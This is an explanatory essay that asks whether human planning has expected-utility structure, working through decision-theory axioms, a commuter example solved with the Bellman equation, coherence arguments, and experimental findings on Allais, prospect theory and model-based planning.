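# Whether human planning has the structure of expected utility

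## What it means for planning to have expected-utility structure

Expected utility theory is a mathematical account of choice under uncertainty in which an agent predicts the possible outcomes of each option, assigns each outcome a value, weights the values by probability and takes the option with the highest total. Daniel Bernoulli proposed a version in 1738, but modern economists made little use of it, as Starmer recounts in *Friedman's Risky Methodology* (2004), until John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it in the 1940s from a few conditions on preference. Today economists model people with it, computer scientists build planning software on it, and many philosophers treat it as the standard of rational choice. Whether people plan this way is a separate question, and it is hard to answer because the theory combines several claims that can be true or false independently.

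### A train to catch

Suppose a traveller wants to catch the nine o'clock train. A bus gets her to the station on time with probability 0.7, and a taxi with probability 0.95. If either is late, it arrives at five past nine. The train leaves ten minutes late one day in five, independently of the traffic, and on those days she catches it even if she arrives late. Her probability of catching the train is therefore 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76 by bus and 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.96 by taxi.

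Say that catching the train is worth 100 to her and missing it 0, that the taxi fare costs her 15 on the same scale, and that the bus is free. Then:

EU(bus) = 0.76 × 100 + 0.24 × 0 = 76

EU(taxi) = 0.96 × 85 + 0.04 × (−15) = 81

She should take the taxi. The general formula for an option a, with possible outcomes o, is

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

where p(o | a) is the probability of the outcome given the option, and u is the utility function, an assignment of numbers to outcomes that represents how strongly she prefers them. The sum is the option's expected utility.

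Under the formula, her choice depends on q, the chance that the train leaves late. The bus scores 70 + 30q and the taxi 80 + 5q, so the two are equal at q = 0.4. On a line where more than four trains in ten leave late, she should take the bus.

### Choices that follow one another

That calculation treated taking the bus as a single decision, but she can get off partway. Suppose the bus reaches a bridge halfway to the station, where she sees whether the road ahead is clear (probability 0.7) or jammed. If it is jammed, she can stay on the bus and hope the train is late, or take a cab the rest of the way, which costs 10 and gets her to the station on time with probability 0.8.

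The standard model for problems of this kind is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to another, and rewards collected on the way. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The best achievable value of a state s then obeys the Bellman equation:

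V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

In words, a state is worth whatever its best action brings in immediately, plus the value of the states that action may lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards; here it can be 1. One solves the equation from the end backwards:

- At the bridge, road jammed: staying on the bus is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20. The cab catches the train with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, so it is worth 84 − 10 = 74. She should hail the cab, and V(jammed) = 74.
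- At the bridge, road clear: V(clear) = 100.
- At home: the taxi is worth 81, as before. The bus is now worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 74 = 92.2.

The bus was the worse option when she had to stick with it, but it is the better one when she can count on choosing well later. A planner of this kind therefore has to work out its future choices before it can make the first.

### What the axioms secure

So far we have taken the utilities as given. Von Neumann and Morgenstern started with preferences and showed when a utility function exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes preference as a comparative attitude, in which preferring A to B means finding A more desirable or more worth choosing. Here the preferences are between lotteries, which are options that yield each of several outcomes with a stated probability. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin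 and colleagues, 2022) gives the four axioms in a convenient form.

*Completeness* requires that for any two lotteries A and B, the agent finds A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A, or both. Indifference satisfies this, but some people have no view on how to rank, say, justice against mercy, which violates it. *Transitivity* requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. *Continuity* requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. *Independence*, the strongest of the four, requires that A is at least as good as B if and only if, for every C and every probability p strictly between 0 and 1, the mixture pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C. For example, somebody who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer "apple on heads,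 chocolate on tails" to "banana on heads, chocolate on tails", however the coin is weighted. Many people violate independence in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function u exists such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The proof starts by assigning utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. By continuity, every outcome in between has a break-even gamble between those two. If the traveller is indifferent between a certain seat on the 9:30 and a 60 percent chance of the nine o'clock (with no train at all otherwise), the 9:30 has utility 0.6. Independence lets her replace each outcome in a lottery with its break-even gamble without changing how the lottery ranks. Every lottery then becomes some chance of the best outcome and otherwise the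 worst. She prefers lotteries with a higher chance of the best outcome, and that chance equals Σ p × u, the lottery's expected utility.

The utility numbers are unique up to a positive affine transformation: multiplying them all by a positive constant and adding any constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves the preferences they represent unchanged. It is therefore meaningful to say that one difference in utility is twice as big as another, but not that one outcome has twice as much utility as another. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, verified both the existence and uniqueness results in the proof assistant Lean 4.

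The theorem alone does not imply the Bellman equation. If the outcomes are whole histories, the axioms give a utility for each complete history but do not guarantee that this utility splits into rewards for separate steps. Bowling and colleagues prove that it splits, in the form u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for a step t followed by a history h, exactly when preferences also obey a fifth axiom. For the undiscounted case, suppose a fair coin decides whether a traveller gets a holiday or a day at the office, and one of the two outcomes would begin with a wait in a queue. The axiom requires her to be indifferent about which outcome has the queue. If she thinks a queue spoils a holiday more than it spoils a working day, her preferences violate the fifth axiom, though they can still satisfy the original four.

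Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have stated probabilities, but a traveller isn't told the probability that her train will be late. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive probabilities from preferences too. *Subjective Expected Utility* (Denti, 2015) sets out his framework, in which an event is a set of states and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. If the traveller is offered either £50 if the train is late or £50 if it rains tonight, and she picks the first, she thinks a late train is more likely than rain. Her probability can be measured by comparing the bet on the train with a bet on drawing one of the first k tickets out of a hundred. If she is indifferent at k = 20, her probability is 0.2. This works only if her choice of bet does not depend on the size of the prize and £50 is worth as much to her in the rain as in the sun. Savage's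 axioms require both. Once the probabilities are known, every act is a lottery, and utilities can be derived much as von Neumann and Morgenstern derived them. Savage's theorem yields one probability function together with a utility function.

### Behaving as if, and actually doing it

Both theorems derive numbers from preferences. They don't establish whether anything in the agent's head corresponds to those numbers, so people use the term "expected utility" for two quite different claims.

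The *as-if claim* is that behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility, whatever produces it. Milton Friedman's example was an expert billiards player, who makes his shots as if he knew the formulas for the best directions of travel, could judge the angles exactly by eye and could do the calculation in a flash. Nobody supposes that he does this, but the assumption predicts his shots well, because a player who could not somehow reach much the same result would not be an expert. Friedman and Savage said the same of expected utility in 1948, in a passage that Starmer quotes. They wrote that people "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utilities", and that the theory should be judged only by the accuracy of its predictions, not by whether psychologists can find any trace of the calculating. Writing alone in 1954, Savage was more modest and called it "a crude and shallow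 empirical theory", useful in limited domains.

The *process claim* is that the mind or brain contains parts that serve as probabilities and utilities, and combines them. It can be false even if the as-if claim is true. Moving the billiards player to a table with much slower cloth would help show whether he computes his shots. If he does, he can enter the new friction and play on, but if ten years of practice tuned his arm to the old cloth, he will miss for a while.

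The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* suggests that inference to the best explanation supports moving from the first claim to the second: if a person's preferences fit the formula, the likeliest reason is that beliefs and desires of roughly that shape produced them. That seems reasonable where the fit is close and nothing else would account for it. But Friedman offered another explanation in the case of business firms. Firms that fail to maximise profit go under, so the survivors look like maximisers however they make their decisions. Practice and habit could similarly bring a person's preferences into line with the formula, however that person makes decisions.

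### Why any behaviour maximises something

The as-if claim has a worse problem than missing machinery. Without further restrictions it is true of everything.

A policy π is a rule that fixes what an agent does after each possible history h. For any such policy, we can define a utility for each step: u(h, a) = 1 if π takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent values the discounted sum of these utilities, with a discount factor γ below 1. An agent that follows π gets 1 at every step, for a total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). No agent can get more, since 1 is the maximum at any step, and an agent that departs from π even once gets 0 at that step and cannot recover the loss later. So π maximises expected utility, whatever the agent believes about its surroundings. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016)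 states this construction in passing, and Shah's essay *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* centres on it.

If there are no restrictions on the utility function, a man who walks in circles outside the station until his train has gone counts as an expected utility maximiser, because the function can assign the highest utility to walking in circles.

Even so, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not trivial, Shah explains, because its axioms mostly concern lotteries and constrain an agent's preferences when there are gambles to compare. Someone who watches an agent take one path through a world without chance sees no choices between lotteries. The axioms then require only a transitive ranking of outcomes, which is easy to construct by putting the chosen path on top.

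Even for choices between gambles, expected utility can rule out less when outcomes may be described freely. *Why MEU?*, a textbook chapter on maximising expected utility, discusses Mark Machina's example of a mother who has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright. If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it", no utilities fit her preference, because the expected utility of a fair toss is the average of the two utilities, which cannot be higher than both. If the outcomes include how the treat was allocated, "Ben gets it by a fair toss" can have a higher utility than "Ben gets it outright", and the formula fits her preference.

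The repair conflicts with the theorem, which needs outcomes that can be freely combined into gambles. Measuring the utility of "Ben gets it by decree" by von Neumann's method requires asking how the mother ranks lotteries that yield it, but a lottery that yields an outcome not settled by chance is a contradiction. Savage's version likewise needs consequences that are logically independent of the states. If utility may depend on anything at all, it can fit every choice, but the theorem that was supposed to show that the fit meant something no longer applies.

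### What gives the claim content

One remedy is to limit what utility may depend on. *A simple toy coherence theorem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, illustrates this with a deterministic MDP in which the agent may care only about the final state. Suppose the agent can move from any state to any other at each step but always stays where it is. Staying at A when it could have gone to B implies that A is at least as valuable as B, and staying at B implies the reverse. The same holds for every pair, so the policy is optimal only if all final states are equally good, in which case every policy is optimal. A dislike of moving would explain the agent's behavior, but that is a value attached to the path, which the setting excludes. Because the setting involves no chance, the example tests only whether the agent's ranking is consistent, not whether the agent weights probabilities correctly.

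Independent evidence about what somebody wants also helps us test whether they choose the best way to get it. As *Why MEU?* points out, players in the world chess championship want to win and can see the board. Given this, a blundered queen counts against the hypothesis that they choose the best move.

The other remedy is to change the circumstances and see whether the choice changes as it should. *Discovering Agents* (2022) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. For probabilities, the test can be quite exact. On mornings when she cannot leave the bus halfway, the traveller in the example should take the taxi if fewer than 40 percent of trains run late and the bus if more than 40 percent do. A man who takes taxis from habit makes the same choice as she does at 20 percent, but at 60 percent he still takes the taxi when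 she would take the bus. Someone could still write down a utility function that also fits his choice at 60 percent, but only after seeing him make it.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns the as-if claim into a matter of degree. The method is to name a utility function, model how agents at every level of competence at that goal would behave, and measure how much better the best-fitting model predicts the actual behaviour than random guessing does. In the paper's example, a mouse has a piece of cheese to its left or right. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, one that heads for the cheese every time scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2, the maximum for a single two-way choice), and one that heads for it 80 percent of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures any systematic relation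 to the cheese, in either direction. Unlike the bare claim that a mouse maximises utility, the claim that cheese predicts its movements to the extent of 0.19 could be false.

### Seven features

The claim that human planning has expected-utility structure may have content only once someone specifies what utility depends on and how choices should respond, so it helps to examine the theory's features separately. Seven of them matter for human planning.

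1. Forecasting: the agent judges options by their predicted outcomes. The traveller compares bus and taxi by where each is likely to leave her at nine.
2. Separate beliefs and values: how likely an outcome seems does not depend on how good or bad it is, and the reverse. Someone who expects the bus to be punctual because she badly needs it to be lacks this feature.
3. Linear weighting: each outcome counts in exact proportion to its probability. Going from a 95 percent chance to certainty must matter exactly as much as going from 40 percent to 45.
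4. One scale: the agent compares all goods and costs in a single measure of value, so that a fare and a missed train are amounts of the same thing.
5. Fixed utilities: the values of outcomes are settled before planning starts, and planning does not change them.
6. Forward-looking choice: at each moment only what can still happen matters, and past decisions carry no weight of their own. On the jammed bus, this morning's resolution to save money counts for nothing.
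7. Outcome-only valuation: value attaches to how the world turns out and not to how the agent acts. The theorems do not require it, but predictions about agents that steer the world often assume it.

These features come from different parts of the theory. Linear weighting by probability comes mainly from the independence axiom. The single scale of value depends on completeness and continuity, since continuity rules out any good so important that an agent would never give up even a tiny chance of it for something lesser. Savage's conditions on bets separate beliefs from values. The Bellman equation makes choice forward-looking by giving a state the same value however the agent reached it, but a utility function over whole histories can give weight to a promise made yesterday. Fixed utilities are more of a background assumption, since the theorems take one set of preferences as given and do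 not explain where they came from.

A mind may therefore have some of these features without the others. A person can forecast carefully several steps ahead and still give unlikely outcomes more weight than their probability warrants. Another may weight probabilities correctly in decisions about money but have no common measure for money and friendship. A traveller who would rather miss her train than push past the people queuing for it may have the first six features and lack only the seventh.

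## Choosing between lotteries

Linear weighting is the easiest of the seven features to test, because an experimenter can print the probabilities on the page and ask people to choose. Economists and psychologists have done this since the early 1950s, and many of their subjects do not weight outcomes in proportion to probability. It is less clear how far these subjects depart from linear weighting, and whether they would make the same choices if they noticed the departure.

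### Allais's two pairs

Maurice Allais published his problem in 1953, with prizes in French francs. Here it is in dollars, with each lottery laid out as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

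People choose first between A and B, then between C and D. Many take A, a certain million, to avoid B's small risk of winning nothing. In the second pair, they will probably win nothing whichever they choose. C's 11 percent chance of winning and D's 10 percent chance look much alike, so many of the same people take D for its larger prize.

No utility function fits both choices. Preferring A to B means that

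u(1m) > 0.10 u(5m) + 0.89 u(1m) + 0.01 u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 u(1m) from both sides gives

0.11 u(1m) > 0.10 u(5m) + 0.01 u(0).

Preferring D to C means that

0.10 u(5m) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1m) + 0.89 u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides gives

0.10 u(5m) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1m),

which is the reverse of the earlier result. The derivation assumes nothing about the three utilities, so neither greed nor caution can explain the pattern. The table makes the conflict visible. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever lottery one picks, so the independence axiom requires people to ignore them. On the remaining eleven tickets A is identical to C, and B to D. Anyone who takes A should take C.

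Perhaps getting nothing feels worse after turning down a sure million than after losing a long shot. Counting these as different outcomes would make the choices fit the formula, but it would weaken the theorem in the same way as in the case of the mother and her coin toss.

### The common-ratio problem

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used a simpler problem in *Prospect Theory* (1979). They asked 95 people to make two hypothetical choices. In the first, 80 percent took 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain over an 80 percent chance of 4,000. In the second, which divided both probabilities by four, 65 percent took a 20 percent chance of 4,000 over a 25 percent chance of 3,000.

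If the utility of winning nothing is 0, the first majority choice requires u(3,000) to be more than 0.8 × u(4,000). The second requires 0.25 × u(3,000) to be less than 0.20 × u(4,000), which means u(3,000) must be less than 0.8 × u(4,000). Dividing both probabilities by four leaves their ratio unchanged, so economists call the shift toward the riskier option the common-ratio effect.

Prospect theory, the model that Kahneman and Tversky proposed in response, replaces both parts of the expected-utility formula. A value function v takes the place of utility. It applies to gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually the status quo, rather than to final wealth. It flattens out as gains or losses grow, and it is steeper for losses than for gains, a property known as loss aversion. A weighting function w takes the place of probability, raising small probabilities and lowering large ones.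 In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated both from experimental choices:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61) for gains

With these numbers v(3,000) is about 1,148 and v(4,000) about 1,478. The weights are 0.607 for a probability of 0.80, 0.291 for 0.25 and 0.261 for 0.20, while certainty keeps a weight of 1. So:

- 3,000 for certain: 1 × 1,148 = 1,148
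- 80 percent chance of 4,000: 0.607 × 1,478 ≈ 897
- 25 percent chance of 3,000: 0.291 × 1,148 ≈ 334
- 20 percent chance of 4,000: 0.261 × 1,478 ≈ 386

The model predicts that people will choose the certain amount in the first pair and the larger prize in the second, as most of the 95 people did. The ratio of the two probabilities is 0.8 in both pairs, but the ratio of their weights rises from 0.61 in the first to 0.90 in the second. The same weighting function accounts for Allais's pattern. Raising a probability from 99 percent to certainty adds about 0.088 to its weight, while raising it from 10 to 11 percent adds about 0.009.

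Prospect theory keeps much of the structure of expected utility. A person who chooses this way still predicts outcomes, values them, multiplies each value by a weight and takes the option with the largest sum. If the theory is right, people don't weight outcomes in proportion to their probability, and they measure outcomes from a reference point that moves, but they could still have most of the other features.

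### Ten thousand choices

Allais, Kahneman and Tversky picked problems on which they expected the formula to fail. Such problems can show that people violate expected utility, but not how inaccurate the formula is across choices in general. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) came closer to measuring that. The researchers collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than thirty times as many as the largest earlier dataset, and paid each participant according to one of their choices.

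Dataset size matters because small datasets favour simple theories. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes a 2015 competition in which psychologists' models generally beat off-the-shelf machine learning, with 90 pairs of gambles to learn from. With thousands of pairs, Peterson and colleagues could use a neural network to find the best version of each theory. For expected utility, they fixed the probability of choosing a gamble as proportional to exp(η Σ p × u), where η measures how consistently people choose the better option, and the network could learn any smooth utility function u. For prospect theory, the network also learned the weighting function. The least constrained model was a network with no theory built in, which took in both gambles and returned a choice probability.

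They scored each model on pairs it had not seen, by how often it predicted the option that most people chose:

| Model | Majority choice predicted |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned utilities | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, learned values and weights | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.81% |

Expected utility predicts these choices fairly well, and dropping linear weighting improves its accuracy by less than one percentage point. The learned weighting function raised small probabilities, but much less than researchers usually find, which Peterson and colleagues attribute partly to the wider range of problems. Some of the 15 percent that even the free network missed is presumably noise. When people split almost evenly on a pair, a few choices can change which option has the majority.

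Expected utility and prospect theory both also assume that people value each gamble separately and then compare the two values. Predictions improved most when the model dropped this assumption and let the value of one gamble depend on the other. Peterson and colleagues added this dependence in steps to see which kind mattered. Letting the utility of a prize vary with the other prizes in the same gamble helped only slightly. Letting it also vary with the prizes in the competing gamble helped a lot, and adding the competing gamble's probabilities helped little more. So the utility of $20 seems to depend on the prizes in the other gamble. People who choose this way may even violate transitivity, because the value of A when B is the alternative need not equal its value when C is.

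The mixture of theories is their attempt to put this into a readable form. It contains two utility functions and two weighting functions, and small networks use the features of both gambles to set how much each is used. One of the learned weighting functions is linear, as in expected utility, and the other overweights small probabilities. One utility function treats gains and losses alike, and the other is loss-averse. The largest prize, the smallest prize and the spread of prizes best predicted which utility function the model used. When every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model instead assigns a fixed probability to choosing the worse gamble. The model also predicted individuals somewhat better than prospect theory did (mean squared error 0.058 against 0.063), so the mixture is not only a result of averaging over different people. Linear weighting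 may describe people on some problems but not others.

### Would people stand by these choices?

A person who violates independence may be weighing risks in a way that is inconsistent with the theory, or may be trying to follow the theory and making a mistake. The person's planning aims at something other than expected utility only in the first case. Savage is the best-known example of the second. He first chose A and D, then laid the lotteries out by ticket and switched from D to C. He wrote that in reversing his preference he had "corrected an error".

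Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people react as Savage did. They showed 110 subjects, mostly students, six axioms as rules drawn with coloured circles and asked whether they wanted each rule to choose for them or would rather choose for themselves. To catch people who would agree to anything, they mixed in the opposite of each axiom, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, you get C over A". Subjects accepted the axioms about 85 percent of the time (83 percent for independence) and the opposites about 10 percent.

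The subjects then chose between lotteries, and 75 percent of those who had accepted independence violated it. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people where their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, and invited them to change the choice, the rule, both or neither. People changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of cases, gave up the rule in 13 percent, and left the conflict unresolved in 37 percent.

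Those percentages pool all six axioms, and the result for independence alone is different. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data axiom by axiom to test whether people revise their choices more often to fit an axiom than to fit its opposite. Someone who revises equally often toward either may just be deferring to whatever rule is on the screen. Only transitivity and the rule that removing an option nobody picked should not change the choice passed this test. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment on independence, people changed 31 percent of the conflicting choices to fit the axiom and 31 percent to fit its opposite.

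That undercuts the claim that people see these violations as mistakes, but it doesn't show that they endorse them. Bayle and colleagues suspect that violations involving mixtures of lotteries are hard to recognise, even when the rule is shown alongside them. But they also cite work by Humphrey and Kruse (2024) in which subjects kept violating independence after hearing Savage's argument for it. Slovic and Tversky found the same in 1974.

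### Noise

People also make random errors, which can produce the pattern of a common-ratio effect even when their preferences satisfy independence. Suppose everybody maximises expected utility and mildly prefers the certain 3,000, but errs more often when the two options are close in expected utility. Dividing both probabilities by four also divides the gap in expected utility by four. Under the usual logistic model of error, a person who takes the certain amount 80 percent of the time will take the safer option in the second pair only 59 percent of the time.

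*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan et al., 2024) addresses this problem by using valuations instead of choices. Participants stated the amount of money that would make two lotteries equally good, once at the original probabilities and once with both scaled down. Expected utility implies the same amount both times, and errors that are as likely to be too high as too low cancel out on average. The study found no systematic common-ratio preference, although the same participants showed the usual common-ratio effect when they made choices.

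This seriously challenges the standard reading of the common-ratio effect, but it probably doesn't explain away Kahneman and Tversky's result. Logistic error pulls choices toward an even split, so it cannot turn an 80 percent majority for the safer option into a 35 percent minority.

### Lotteries without risk

People may also misjudge lotteries because they are hard to evaluate, as they would any awkward sum. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this by comparing lotteries with riskless versions of them. He described each lottery as a hundred boxes, for instance 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, the subject receives the contents of one box opened at random, while in the riskless "mirror" version, the subject receives the average of all hundred boxes, here $22.50. A subject who values this mirror at any other amount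 is making a mistake, whatever their attitude to risk.

In Oprea's main experiment, 184 people valued lotteries and mirrors by choosing between each one and a rising list of sure amounts. On average they overvalued small chances of a gain and undervalued large ones, and did the reverse for losses, as prospect theory predicts. The same pattern appeared for mirrors and was about 97 percent as strong. People who deviated more on lotteries also deviated more on mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. If the pattern came from attitudes to risk, people should show it for lotteries but not for mirrors, and only 14 percent did. Oprea concluded that much of what researchers call probability weighting is a systematic mistake in valuing complicated objects.

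Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reply that the experiment confused people. Three-quarters of the subjects had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, the median subject valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn added on the blog Data Colada that 21 percent of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 percent chance of $25 above a 90 percent chance of the same amount, compared with about 3 percent in earlier studies.

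He also pointed out that careless answers in this design look like what prospect theory predicts. Somebody who picks at random from a list from $0 to $25 will value every gamble at about $12.50 on average, which is far too much for a 10 percent chance, worth $2.50 in expectation, and far too little for a 90 percent chance, worth $22.50. People who are careless about lotteries are probably careless about mirrors too, which would produce a correlation between the two.

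Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the comprehension questions were meant to train subjects, who improved as they went along. He also showed that the critics' result depends on using medians. Among subjects with no training errors, average valuations of mirrors still deviate in the direction of prospect theory, and valuations of mirrors and lotteries remain correlated. In a shorter *Reply to Data Colada*, he added that he does not reject prospect theory as a description of what people choose, but disputes how those choices should be interpreted.

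The reply shows that the pattern in mirrors persists among the better-trained subjects. But the reply relies on averages, which a minority of careless answers can shift without changing the median. Asking people to choose between two options avoids that distortion. The results of such studies conflict. Wu, one of the critics, found that people treat lotteries and mirrors quite differently, whereas Oprea cites a study by Vieider that found people treat them almost the same.

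The most informative test so far comes from *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments with more than 4,000 subjects. In the risky tasks, people chose between a sure amount and a chance of $30, or between the same two options with both probabilities cut to a fifth. In the riskless tasks, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, which subjects had to work out from a formula. When people simply chose, the share taking the safer option was 17 percentage points lower in the scaled-down lotteries than in the original ones. The drop was 14 points in the riskless counterparts, much as Oprea would predict.

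Before every choice, other subjects had to fill in a table with the chance of drawing each colour of ticket and what it paid. The effect then stayed at 15 points for lotteries but became much weaker in the riskless tasks. A red box reminding people that a task involved no risk also weakened the effect in those tasks. For lotteries, the effect was larger when people had filled in the table correctly (15 points) than when they had not (8 points).

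Many people who showed the pattern in the riskless tasks had apparently mistaken them for risky ones, so confusion explains the results for mirrors better than those for lotteries. Two doubts remain about the lotteries. First, a correct table doesn't guarantee a sound choice, since a quarter of the outright mistakes in the riskless tasks came from people who had filled in their tables correctly. Second, logistic error could easily produce a fall from 74 to 59 percent choosing the safer option among people who maximise expected utility, a question Bernheim and colleagues explicitly set aside. Misunderstanding now looks like a poor explanation of the common-ratio effect, but it is still unclear how much of the effect is preference and how much is noise.

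### What the experimenter supplies

Bernheim and colleagues divide a decision into characterization (finding the options and working out what each may lead to) and selection (judging the consequences and picking an option). Lottery experiments study almost only selection. The experimenter states the options, payoffs and probabilities, so characterization requires little more than reading them correctly.

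The traveller on her way to the station isn't given a list of options and probabilities, as people in lottery experiments are. If she never thinks of getting off the bus at the bridge and taking a cab, weighting probabilities perfectly will not help. Someone who gives Allais's answers but thinks of the cab may catch more trains than someone who satisfies every axiom over only the options she thought of. Lottery choices can show how people treat a probability once they have one, but not whether they form probabilities at all when planning a journey.

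When people have to learn the probabilities from experience, even the direction of the distortion can change. Hertwig and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, let one group read descriptions of lotteries while another pressed buttons and watched the payoffs. Offered 3 points for certain or an 80 percent chance of 4, most readers took the certain amount and most button-pressers took the gamble. This is partly because people take small samples. If a train leaves late one time in five, a traveller who has caught it seven times has a 21 percent chance (0.8^7) of never having seen it leave late. If she hasn't, she may give a late departure no weight, even if she would overweight the same probability in a written description.

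## Looking several moves ahead in a decision tree

In a lottery experiment, participants are told the possible outcomes and their probabilities, so they don't have to forecast them. To test forecasting, psychologists use games in which each move determines which moves are possible next, so a player has to work out where a sequence of moves will lead. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research, and its glossary defines planning as mentally simulating the consequences of possible actions and "selecting the one that maximizes expected value".

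By that definition, everyone who plans maximises expected value, and a traveller who imagines how each route might go and then takes the one whose worst outcome is least bad doesn't count as planning. Evidence that people plan therefore supports expected utility theory only if the researchers had a way to recognise planning without assuming the theory.

### What the experiments can test

Researchers can't observe planning directly, so they usually fit several models to people's choices and compare how well each predicts them. The result depends on which models they include. Nearly all models in this field compute a total reward for each option. They differ in how much they search of the decision tree, a diagram of successive choices and their outcomes. If one such model predicts better than another, we learn something about how people search, but little about whether they add up values.

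The tasks also build in some of the seven features. Players collect points or money, which gives them a single scale of value, and the experimenter sets in advance how much each move earns. In many of the tasks, the result of every move is certain, so players don't have to weight outcomes by probability.

Researchers can test for forecasting without assuming that anyone maximises anything. Solway and Botvinick (2012), in *Goal-Directed Decision Making as Probabilistic Inference*, call a decision goal-directed if it rests on knowledge of what an action leads to and how much that outcome is worth. An experimenter can change either the outcome or its worth and see whether behaviour changes too. In a 2009 experiment by Ostlund and colleagues, rats got sucrose for pressing the right lever and then the left, and a different sugar for the opposite order. After eating their fill of one sugar, they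 more often pressed the sequence that yielded the other. In a maze that Tolman and Honzik built in 1930, rats whose shortest path was blocked took the second shortest or the longest, depending on where the barrier was.

An animal that only repeated rewarded actions would need new practice before it changed its behavior. These rats apparently used a forecast instead, though the experiments don't show how they combined its parts.

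### The two-step task

A person can also choose well without forecasting, by repeating actions that led to reward before. Computer scientists call this model-free learning, as opposed to model-based learning, which uses a model of the situation to look ahead. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a game that distinguishes the two kinds of learning.

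In each round, the player first chooses between symbols A and B. Symbol A leads to a pink screen 70 percent of the time and a blue screen 30 percent of the time, and symbol B has the reverse odds. Each screen then offers a choice between two more symbols, whose chances of paying out drift slowly between 25 and 75 percent, so the player has to keep learning.

The informative rounds are those in which a rare transition ends in a win. Suppose a player thinks the best symbol on either screen wins half the time, and she moves her estimates 40 percent of the way toward each new result. She picks A, unexpectedly lands on the blue screen, and wins.

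- If she learns model-free, the win raises her value for A from 0.5 to 0.7, while B stays at 0.5. She picks A again.
- If she learns model-based, the win raises her value for the blue screen to 0.7. A is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56, and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64. She switches to B, because B is the better way to reach the blue screen.

After a win that followed a common transition, both kinds of learner would repeat A.

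Seventeen people played 201 rounds each, and as a group they showed both patterns. They tended to repeat a first choice that had ended in a win, but less so if the transition had been rare. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixes the two kinds of value, the median player gave 61 percent of the weight to model-free values and 39 percent to model-based ones. The model-free pattern was reliable in 14 of the 17 people, the model-based pattern in 10, and both in 7.

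Later work has made these percentages harder to interpret. As Kuperwajs and colleagues recount, some researchers argue that a more sophisticated kind of model-free learning can produce the pattern that looks like planning, while others argue that people who look model-free may be planning with a mistaken idea of how the game works. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* raises another possibility in its title, that players learn pairs of moves as single units. According to *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, the original game also gave players no real incentive to be model-based. People who didn't plan in it may therefore still have been able to.

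If a game's odds never changed, even a purely model-free player might eventually make the same choices as a planner. The as-if claim would then be true of that player, even though it never forecast anything.

### Turning back at a loss

Two steps with two options each are easy to think through, but decision trees grow quickly. With K options at each of N steps, there are K^N sequences, so eight moves with two options each give 256. In chess, where a player has about thirty moves available at each turn, two moves by each side give about 810,000 sequences. People have to leave most of a tree that large unexplored, and we can learn something about how they forecast from how they do this.

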